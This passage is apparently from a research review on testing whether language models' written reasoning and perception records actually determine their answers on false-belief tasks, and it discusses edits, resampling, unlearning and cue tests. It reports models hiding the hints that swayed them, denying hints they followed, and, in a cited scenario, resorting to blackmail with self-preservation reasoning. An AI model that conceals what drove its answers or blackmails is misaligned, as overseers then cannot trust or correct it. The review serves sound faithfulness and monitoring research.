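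Some evidence suggests that separate calls make answers depend more on the written steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) inserted mistakes into several kinds of reasoning. The model changed its answer most often when it had split the question into subquestions and answered them separately.

Event hiding complicates the measurement because adding Liam's name to the record also puts the sentence about the bottle back into the answering call. To vary only the statement about who saw the event, the experimenter would have to show every event in both conditions, as Jung and colleagues did with their gold records. But those records repeat the whole story, including the sentence in which Liam leaves, so the model can answer without using the list of perceivers.

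### Edits that should make no difference

A record effect of 0.285 might mean only that the model reacts to odd or altered text. Control edits can test this.

The closest control requires a second sentence in the record, "Jackson saw Owen move the radish to the bottle". The experimenter changes "saw" to "did not see" in that sentence and leaves the one about Liam alone. Jackson is present in both stories, so this edit conflicts with the story as much as a false statement about Liam would, but it has no bearing on where Liam will look. If it shifted the rate of "bottle" answers by 0.20, much of the 0.285 could be a reaction to any such conflict.

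A paraphrase states the same content in different words, for instance "Liam missed Owen's moving the radish to the bottle". The rate should stay about the same. If it doesn't, the model may be responding to a word such as "not".

For each combination of story and record, half the trials should use "crate or bottle?" and half "bottle or crate?", so that a preference for the first option can't look like an effect of the record. It also makes sense to start the radish in the bottle in half the stories, in case the model tends to answer that people look for radishes in crates regardless of the story.

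### Counting stories rather than answers

Each story should be its own comparison, because some stories produce "bottle" far more often than others whatever the record states. For story i, let pᵢ be the rate of "bottle" in each combination. The record effect for that story is

dᵢ = ½ [pᵢ(left, saw) − pᵢ(left, not) + pᵢ(stayed, saw) − pᵢ(stayed, not)].

The overall estimate is the mean of dᵢ over n stories, and its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ. With 100 stories, a mean of 0.285 and an invented s of 0.30, the standard error is 0.03 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.34.

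When a model samples its answers, estimating each pᵢ requires repeated runs. If the true rate is 0.35, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.11, and one from 100 answers about 0.05. More answers make the estimate for one story more precise but don't show whether the result holds for other stories, so five stories with 20 answers each are much weaker evidence than 100 stories.

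Even a hundred stories may contain less information than the formula assumes, because ToMi's stories come from templates. Changing Liam to Lucas and the radish to a melon doesn't create an independent test. The interval calculation should therefore treat each template as one unit or resample whole templates.

Counting how often the answer changes after an edit can be misleading when the model samples its answers. Suppose it answers "bottle" 35% of the time with a given record. Two answers to that same record will then differ 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 45.5% of the time, even without an edit. Comparing the rate of "bottle" answers with and without the edit avoids this problem because random changes in the two directions tend to cancel.

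A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the record has no effect. A confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.04 would rule out all but very small average effects, while one from −0.15 to 0.25 would also be consistent with much larger ones.

### Letting the model rewrite a step

An edited record may be unlike anything the model would write. For that reason, the edit might not change the answer, even when the model's answers normally depend on its records.

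One alternative is *resampling*, in which the model itself writes the replacement. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on ten hard maths problems. They went back to each sentence of its reasoning, had the model continue from just before that sentence 100 times, and kept the continuations whose next sentence had a different meaning. The importance of sentence S is

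D_KL [ p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ],

where p(A) is the distribution of final answers with S in place and p(A′ | T differs from S) is the distribution with a different sentence T. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart they are. It doesn't show the direction of the change, so for "crate" and "bottle" a plain difference in rates is more informative.

Bogdan and colleagues also stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Calculations had the largest effect in that test. When the model could continue its reasoning, planning and backtracking sentences mattered more, possibly because earlier sentences had already determined which calculations would follow.

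The same thing could happen with a perception record. Once the model has written that Liam left before the move, it will almost always write next that he didn't see the move. Resampling that second line gives few different versions to compare, and most of the effect on the answer is attributed to the earlier line about leaving. Editing the second line directly is a better test of whether the answer depends on it.

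The concern about unnatural edits has some experimental support. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which reasoning models may resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A small effect from a handwritten record may therefore understate how much a model relies on its own record.

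An experimenter could generate many records for the radish story and pick out those that wrongly state that Liam saw the move. A model's next word depends only on the text in its input, so a record the model wrote affects its answer exactly as the same record would if someone had inserted it. Comparing records within one story also avoids the differences in difficulty between stories that can inflate φ.

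This method has limits too. A record that gets the move wrong may also state that Liam stayed, so the two groups of records could differ in several ways. A strong model might never write a wrong record for such a simple story. Editing the record would then be the only option, and the Jackson control would show how much of the edit's effect came from its oddness.

### Models that repair the record or don't need it

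Another difficulty is that a model may correct the changed record, much as GPT-4 made corrections in the maths experiment. If the record states that Liam saw the move, for example, the model may write "Actually, Liam had already left" and answer "crate".

A model asked to answer immediately can't correct the false statement in writing, though it may still ignore it. Letting the model continue writing before it answers shows how it would behave in ordinary use. It's worth doing both and counting the corrections, to distinguish a model that corrects the record from one that ignores it.

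A model may also use a record it doesn't need. If it can work out from either the story or the record that Liam missed the move, deleting the record won't change its answer. A false record is a better test because it contradicts the story. But a model that follows the story whenever the two conflict would still give the same answer, even if it relies on the record when the story is confusing.

A third version of the story, in which sentence 5 is "Liam gets ready to leave", could help because it leaves unclear whether he was there for the move. If the record has a large effect on this story and almost none on the other two, the model can use the record but doesn't need it when the story is clear.

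A record can also contain the same point more than once, as Jeon and Lee's printed PICTURE response does, so editing one statement may leave others that imply the same thing. Macar and colleagues handled this by resampling again whenever an idea they had removed came back later in the reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Statements of the plan were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect.

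Macar and colleagues also moved reasoning between prompts, much as in the crossed design. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint and placed it under the same question without the hint. The more of this reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer.

### Removing a step from the model's weights

In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) object to text edits in general, because a model can still recall a fact after it is deleted from the chain, so they changed the model's weights instead.

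Their method starts with a chain of thought written by the model. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to unlearn it by making its content words less likely. The copy then answers the question without writing a chain. If unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful.

The experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions, using only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains. Inserting mistakes into the text changed it for 16% to 65%, and unlearning had the higher rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. After unlearning, the models still gave the same answers to about 95% to 99% of other questions from the same dataset, so general damage to the model probably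 explains only a small part of the changes. However, a chain with many sentences offers many chances for the answer to change.

Tutek and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because the unlearning might have failed, or the model might have had another way to reach the same answer. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that step, which is another reason not to judge faithfulness by how plausible the steps look.

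The method is a poor fit for perception records. The fact that Liam missed the move comes from the story rather than from training, and the story is still in the input after unlearning. An experimenter could try to remove the general principle that people don't know about events they didn't perceive, but that should also change the answers to other false-belief questions, so the check for side effects would fail. The method also measures whether the chain describes knowledge that the model uses when it answers without writing anything, which is different from whether the answer causally depends on the written text.

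Tutek and colleagues object that a model can recall from memory what an edit removes from the written record. For belief questions, the model can recover whatever was removed from the story instead, so experiments need to vary the story as well or leave it out of the call that produces the answer.

### Edits to structured records in 2026

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to the proposed test. It used tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into a decision. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and adding up the points, so changing an item from false to true implies a new score. First-order belief questions about the radish are similar, because a full table implies that Liam will look in the last container where he perceived the radish.

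They tested 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and switched off built-in reasoning in those that had it. For each response, they checked whether the decision followed from the structure the model had written, then whether a new decision followed from an edited version of it. These are some of the results for the larger Qwen models.

| Model and task | Decision fits the model's own structure | Decision fits the edited structure | Both |
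|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, chemistry marking | 85% | 86% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B, fact-checking | 85% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B, tracing code | 66% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B, tracing code | 74% | 17% | 16% |

Somov and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by the gap between the first column and the last. This exaggerates the problem, because a model has to get two decisions right to count in the last column and only one to count in the first. In chemistry marking, Qwen3 32B followed the edited checklist as often as its own, yet the gap is 10 points. The first two columns are a fairer comparison, and they still show large drops in fact-checking and code tracing.

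In the code task, the model writes down the value of each variable as a program runs. The program stays in the input, so a capable model can work out the result from it and ignore the edited values. Somov and colleagues think the larger models do this. The radish story is at least as easy to answer directly, so a strong model may also ignore edits to a one-call perception record.

They also tried telling the models that someone might have edited the structure and that the structure should take priority. For Qwen3 8B, the strongest version of this instruction raised the share of responses that passed both checks from 52% to 63% in chemistry marking, but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. In a belief experiment, such an instruction would also test whether the model can follow a record when told to, rather than whether it normally uses its own.

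Training the same model to follow edited structures worked better for chemistry marking, where the share that passed both checks rose to 73%. In fact-checking, the training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% but did not make the model more responsive to edits, as that share stayed at about 30%.

When the models instead passed the structure to a program that calculated the decision, the gap between the first and last columns mostly fell below 3 points. Somov and colleagues conclude that models often fail to follow an edited structure because the calculation is hard for them. But with the program, a model only has to copy the structure accurately. PercepToM's string matching works in a similar way. Both methods make the result depend on a written structure, but they don't show that a model depends on that structure when it works out the answer itself.

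Models also tended to follow edits that made a correct structure wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. But the corrections applied only to items the model had first got wrong, which were probably harder. The crossed design avoids this difference in difficulty by using both records with every story.

### What researchers have tried on belief questions

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that alters a model's written record of who saw what, keeps the story the same, and measures the effect on the answer. Jung and colleagues gave models correct records but no false ones for comparison, so their results can't show how much the answers depended on the records.

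The belief sequences that Nickel and colleagues collected would be easy to edit because the models wrote them in a fixed format. An experimenter could change the last entry for Esther's bag from "vegetables" to "sweets" and count how often the answer changed to match. That would test whether the answer depends on a written belief, but not whether the belief depends on a written perception.

*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes an intervention on beliefs represented as numbers inside a trained model rather than as text. Reversing high-confidence beliefs often changed the actions the model predicted.

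The closest experiment removes the written perceptions rather than changing them. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) presents thought-tracing, a method in which a model keeps several hypotheses about a character's mental state and updates their weights as the story unfolds. Removing the step that infers what the character perceives lowered GPT-4o's scores by 16.2 points on a paraphrased version of ToMi and by 17.0 on FANToM. The perception step helped, but removing it also gave the model less text. Replacing the perception record with a false one of the same length would show whether the hypotheses and the answer change with its content.

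## Influences on the answer that the written steps leave out

Editing a record can show that the answer responds to it, but not what else affects the answer. For example, a model might tend to pick whichever container is listed first in the options. Its record of what Liam saw could still be entirely correct, and the order of the options would not appear in it. To detect influences like this, researchers deliberately add one to the prompt and check whether it appears in the model's reasoning.

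### How a cue test works

A *cue* is a feature of the prompt that can sway the answer without being relevant evidence, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. The experimenter asks a question without the cue, then asks it again with a cue that points to a different answer. Only the questions where the answer moved to the one the cue suggested are kept. The result is the share of those responses whose reasoning mentions the cue:

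mention rate = (answers that moved to the cue's option, with the cue mentioned) / (answers that moved to the cue's option).

If a professor's opinion changes 20 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions the professor in 5 of those 20, the mention rate is 25%. The other 80 responses don't count, because there is no sign that the cue changed them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Their cues included suggested answers and worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

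In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, two sets of exam-style questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off.

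*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the newest large replication, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, several released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a cue and then with each of six cues, all pointing to a wrong answer. The five cues made of added text changed the answer 10,276 times, about a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as having acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

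### What counts as mentioning the cue

Young also scored the responses using a program that searched for telltale phrases and three other models that judged the responses in which the program found none.

| Cue | Answers moved | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
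| An answer key appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. The phrase search counts any response that mentions what the professor believes, while the Claude judge counts only those whose reasoning depends on the hint. A response that mentions the professor's opinion but bases the same answer on other grounds therefore passes the search and may fail with the judge. Young did not check either method against human labels, so it is hard to know which number is more accurate.

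A phrase search can also count a denial as an acknowledgement, since both may contain the word "hint". *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models gave answers that followed a hint in the question but wrote that they saw no hint.

These differences make it risky to compare mention rates across studies. In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the cues, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three reasons: the hints in the newer experiment were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models have become more likely to mention such influences.

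Whether an experimenter finds a mention of the cue also depends on which text they read. By a rough keyword count, the models' reasoning mentioned the cue about 87.5% of the time and their final responses about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B the rates were 93% and 0%. Final responses would leave out many things simply because they are much shorter than the reasoning, though Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. When a reasoning model writes a perception record in its final response, it may have mentioned the cue only in the earlier reasoning, so the experimenter needs to read both.

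For the sixth cue, Young reordered the options so that the target answer always came first. This changed only 186 of 5,976 answers, or about 3%, and some of those might have changed on a second run anyway. Young left this cue out of the comparison because it adds no text for a model to refer to.

Cues that point to the right answer may be harder to detect. Young cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If this holds for belief questions, a cue pointing to "crate" could raise a model's accuracy on the radish story even though its reasoning almost never mentions the cue.

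### Adding a cue to the radish question

An experimenter could run the test on a perception prompt by adding "A professor of psychology thinks the answer is the bottle" to the question about Liam, or by listing the bottle first. A model that would have answered "crate" might then answer "bottle" without mentioning the professor, which can happen in two ways.

The model may correctly record what an agent perceived, then give an answer that doesn't follow from that record. For example, it may write that Liam did not see the move, then answer "bottle". A careful reader can notice the inconsistency.

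The model may instead rewrite the record to fit the answer. It writes that Liam was still in the front yard and watched Owen move the radish, then answers "bottle". The record and the answer agree, so a reader has to check the response against the story to find the error.

The mention rate doesn't distinguish these two cases, since neither response mentions the professor. To tell them apart, the experimenter scores each story's row about the move against the gold record, both with and without the cue. If the row is wrong more often with the cue, the cue is changing the records. Otherwise, the answers are departing from correct records. Records that leave out the move need a separate count because they contradict neither answer.

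When a record has been rewritten, the false row may have led the model to answer "bottle", or the model may have chosen "bottle" because of the professor and written the row without using it. Mediation analysis can distinguish these cases, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies it to hints. The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added but the original reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the reasoning written with the hint replaces the original but the hint is left out. The invented rates of "bottle" below are for three models that all answer "bottle" 65% of the time when the cue is present and they write their own record.

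| Invented model | No cue, original record | Cue, original record | No cue, record written with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the record correct, answers from the cue | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Rewrites the record and uses it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Rewrites the record but doesn't use it | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

An experimenter needs to both read the records and run the swap. The top and bottom rows have identical rates, so the swap can't be used to distinguish a correct record from a false one that the model didn't use, but an experimenter can do this by reading the records. The lower two rows involve the same false text, and only the swap shows which model relied on it.

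Random changes in the model's answers complicate cue tests as well as edits to the record. If a model answers "bottle" 10% of the time with or without the cue, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of stories will change from "crate" to "bottle" by chance, and the test would count those responses as concealing an influence. With four options, a random change often produces an answer that the cue didn't suggest, but with two it always produces the cue's answer. Comparing answer rates over repeated runs helps here too, with the cue suggesting "crate" in half the trials.

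With SimToM and PercepToM, a cue attached to the question comes too late to alter the record, so any effect must appear as an answer that departs from the record. With PICTURE, the model could also write the record to suit an answer. Comparing the error rate in row 6 with and without a cue would show how often this happens.

### Reasoning that fits the answer when nobody adds a cue

Artificial cues can show what influences a model, but not how often such influences matter in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions that arise without such cues. It tested fifteen models on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where answering Yes to both or No to both is contradictory. Each model answered each question ten times with step-by-step reasoning.

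In one pair of questions, researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered No in 198 of 200 responses, and in the published example it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered No in 126 of 200 responses. In the published example for that question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

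Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards Yes or No on similar questions, and the correct answer to the question it did worse on went against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
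| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The rates depend heavily on how carefully the questions are filtered. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, and removing more of the ambiguous questions lowered the range to 0.04% to 13.5%. The strict criteria also miss any contradiction that appears in only a few of the ten responses.

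The contradictory pairs resemble the two outcomes on the radish story. In some, the model changed the facts between responses, for example by giving a film different release dates, which is like rewriting who saw the move. In others, the model kept the same reasoning but failed to reverse its answer, which is like writing a correct record and then answering "bottle". Changing the facts was much more common. In the median model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs had changed facts without any switch of argument.

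If belief questions work the same way, a reader who only checks whether the answer follows from the record will miss most of the problem. But the comparison is imperfect because the film dates come from the model's memory. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts may then determine the answer. This is less plausible for the radish story, which contains the relevant events and stays the same when the question changes.

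A belief version of their test would use two separate questions, "Will Liam look in the crate?" and "Will Liam look in the bottle?". A model that answers Yes to both contradicts itself, and comparing the two records would show whether it also changed its account of what Liam saw.

Lanham and colleagues call reasoning *post-hoc* if the model writes it after the conclusion is settled, and they point out that such reasoning can still be faithful. Post-hoc and unfaithful reasoning may not occur on the same questions. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), unfaithful reasoning is more likely when the model has only a weak initial preference. When its preference is strong, the model tends to give the same answer with or without reasoning.

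This suggests testing cues on stories of different difficulty. The basic radish story is so clear that a professor's opinion may not affect a strong model at all. A cue could more easily affect both the record and the answer in a story where Liam "gets ready to leave", but that story has no gold record for the row about the move. Stories with more characters and several departures would be hard but still have a gold record.

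### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the cue?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that researchers read too much into low mention rates. A written explanation has to compress a very large computation, so it will always leave things out. An incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false.

The paper first reproduces the usual result. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases where the answer changed to match it. In another test, replacing this reasoning with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B with one kind of hint. So in these cases the answer depended on the reasoning, even though the reasoning omitted the hint.

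The mediation analysis supports this. When the hint was a professor's opinion, reasoning that didn't mention the professor still had an indirect effect on the answer in all three small models and on all three datasets. The direct effect was often about as large. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect one.

The researchers also argue that the models were merely being incomplete, but their evidence for this is less convincing. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. With the professor hint and *k* = 16, this chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and below 50% for the other two small models. The researchers rely on the rise in this chance with *k*, but it can never fall as *k* grows. A model that mentions the professor at random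 in 13% of its responses would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89% with 16 responses, yet a user who reads one response would learn about the professor only 13% of the time.

They also argue that random mentions would rise similarly with *k* for every kind of hint, whereas the rates for metadata and visual markers stayed almost flat in the small models. This shows that the kind of hint matters, but the models may simply have had a 13% chance of mentioning a professor and almost no chance of mentioning metadata.

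The judge used to detect mentions of the hint was also inaccurate. By the researchers' own labels, only 36% of the responses it marked as mentioning the hint did, and it found only 31% of the responses that mentioned the hint. The researchers repeated the dots and unlearning tests using only responses that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

In the radish story, the main argument is right about causal dependence. If a model writes "Liam saw the move" because of a professor's remark, then answers "bottle" because of that sentence, its answer depends on its record, even though the record omits the remark. But the record is false, and it doesn't show why the model made the mistake. A test that only checks whether the answer depends on the record would give this response a perfect score.

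Other researchers defend incomplete reasoning on practical grounds. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that reasoning can be very informative for monitoring a model even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour of interest. For example, if a perception record wrongly states that Liam watched the move, a reader with the story can see that the answer is unreliable without knowing what caused the error. A correct record is weaker evidence that the answer is reliable, because the model may not have used it. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that reasoning in general is more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones.

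### Reasoning models and the list of options

In belief tasks, the list of options may act as a cue. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* claims that reasoning models match options, based on a test that removed the options from Hi-ToM, whose questions can have 15 of them. Without the options, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 48.1% to 62.9% in reasoning mode. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. The researchers also read the reasoning and found models searching the list for ways to justify particular options.

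When the model openly discusses the answer options, their influence is visible, and a mention-rate test would count it as acknowledged. With a perception prompt, the more worrying case is that the model writes a tidy record of who saw what, then chooses an answer from the list for other reasons. The study doesn't measure how often that happens.

The paper also found that long reasoning was associated with wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM were concentrated in responses of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 70.6% when it was made to stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer.

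The experiments capped most models' output at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English text, which is about where DeepSeek-R1's errors begin to accumulate. Some of those errors may be responses that were cut off before reaching an answer. That would also explain why forcing an earlier stop helped, and removing 15 options may have helped partly by giving the model less to write about. If the cap applied to o3's hidden reasoning, it could have lowered o3's score at high effort too. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility, so its evidence that long reasoning itself causes errors is weaker than it looks.

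The researchers showed models the answer options only after they had finished reasoning, to keep the options from steering it. This raised accuracy on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. Questions on the last two benchmarks are more open-ended, and the models often reached a conclusion that wasn't among the options. This should be less of a problem for the radish question, because the story names both containers.

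### Do reasoning models do better or worse on beliefs?

De Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable view of reasoning models using altered false-belief stories. In their published scores, Claude earned 10 of 14 points with thinking on and 7 with it off. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini earned between 9 and 9.5.

The difference between the two versions of Claude comes from six questions on which Claude received full credit with thinking and half credit without. In one of them, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why and got half credit. Thinking may mainly have given Claude a chance to make such corrections before answering. With only 14 questions, the difference is quite uncertain.

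No model earned any points on the two questions about a flower that Lin moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while Adu is at school. The flower is in plain view when Adu returns to the room. Claude's reasoning summary correctly states that Adu doesn't know Lin moved the flower, calls this "a classic false belief task", and concludes that he will look on the chest. It doesn't mention what he can see on his return. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. Claude's remark suggests that it may instead have recognized a familiar type of puzzle and stopped tracking what Adu perceives. De Haan and colleagues doubt that such recognition explains the models' success in general, because the models also improved on other kinds of task.

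The studies mostly tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. De Haan and colleagues used short stories, generally with no list of options and no beliefs nested more than one deep in the altered tasks. *To Think or Not To Think* found its largest failures on deeply nested beliefs with long lists of options. Its results by depth show where the two studies overlap.

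| Hi-ToM accuracy | First-order | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (non-reasoning) | 65.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 76.2% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 69.2% | 57.1% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 91.2% | 73.3% | 62.5% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 62.9% | 54.6% | 37.9% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 77.5% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 44.6% |

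On first-order questions, all three reasoning models did better than their counterparts, as de Haan and colleagues' results suggest they would. On fourth-order questions, DeepSeek-R1 did far worse than DeepSeek-V3, but o3 and Qwen3-32B still gained from reasoning. Reasoning models therefore do not all collapse on fourth-order questions, and the output cap may explain part of DeepSeek-R1's poor performance.

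The benefit of more reasoning can also depend on whether the character's belief is true or false. The paper that introduced thought-tracing reported results for o3-mini on a paraphrased version of ToMi, which De Haan and colleagues reprint.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

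With more reasoning effort, o3-mini answered almost every false-belief question correctly, but its average accuracy did not improve because it increasingly treated characters as mistaken when they weren't. A study with only false-belief questions would have found a large benefit from reasoning. The pattern did not hold for o1, whose true-belief accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.0% as its effort increased.

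We can't tell from these scores whether o3-mini wrote that the characters had missed events they saw, or recorded their perceptions correctly and then answered as if the characters were mistaken. OpenAI doesn't disclose the model's full reasoning, so an experimenter would have to ask the model to include a record of what each character perceived in its response, then score that record at each level of reasoning effort.

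## Whether actions follow what was said to be perceived

Another check, which needs no access to a model's reasoning, is to ask the model what a character knows, ask what the character will do, and compare the two answers. If the model answers that Liam doesn't know about the move but predicts that he will look in the bottle, its first answer can't have determined its second. We learn much less from consistent answers, because the model may have inferred each from the story independently.

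### Awareness, behaviour and judgement

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this comparison. In one of its two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? If she pays, is that reasonable?

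The right answers are that Mary isn't aware of what is in the can, that she will pay, and that paying is reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so a model has to infer that she can't see inside the can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories about ten kinds of situation, including second-hand goods with hidden flaws and the contents of locked devices. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three annotators accepted in every respect.

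They tested 21 models, including these seven. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
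| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest of the 21 models. Its awareness score is 34 percentage points higher than its behaviour score, so in at least 34% of the stories it correctly answered that the character was unaware of the hidden fact, yet predicted that the character would act on it. Behaviour scores did not improve steadily with newer reasoning models, and the best one belongs to o1-preview, from 2024.

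*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines the gap for any benchmark of this type:

gap = accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that apply them.

For GPT-5 on SimpleToM, with behaviour and judgement pooled, the gap is 98.5 − 52.2, or about 46 points. The paper reports both accuracies because a gap near zero can mean that a model does well on both types of question or badly on both. A small gap can also hide inconsistent answers. If a model scores 80% on each type but makes its errors on different stories, its answers will clash on 40% of the stories.

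The lowest judgement scores are far below chance, so those models must have systematically labelled Mary's purchase unreasonable. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings with three models, and none scored above 30%. In a sample of 50 stories, people's accuracy fell much less from one question to the next.

A weakness of the benchmark is that every character is unaware. A model that tended to answer "no" to questions about awareness would score close to 100% on them without inferring anything about perception. Gu and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that true-belief stories can't distinguish reasoning about beliefs from reasoning about reality. This justifies including false-belief stories but not leaving out true-belief ones, which would expose the bias. The high awareness scores are therefore weaker evidence about perception than they seem. The mismatch between the awareness answers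 and behaviour remains, whatever produced those answers.

In some cases the model may be predicting what would be prudent given all the facts. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, instead of offering to help. When Gu and colleagues asked it to think step by step, it gave the same answer. It wrote that the toolbox held a dangerous snake and that the neighbour would put safety first, but it wrote nothing about whether the neighbour knew about the snake, so the answer had no perception step to depend on.

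### Reminding the model of its own answer

In the main test, the prompt for predicting behaviour doesn't include the model's answer about awareness, so the mismatches don't show that the model ignored a written statement. Gu and colleagues checked for that in a second test by adding the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt.

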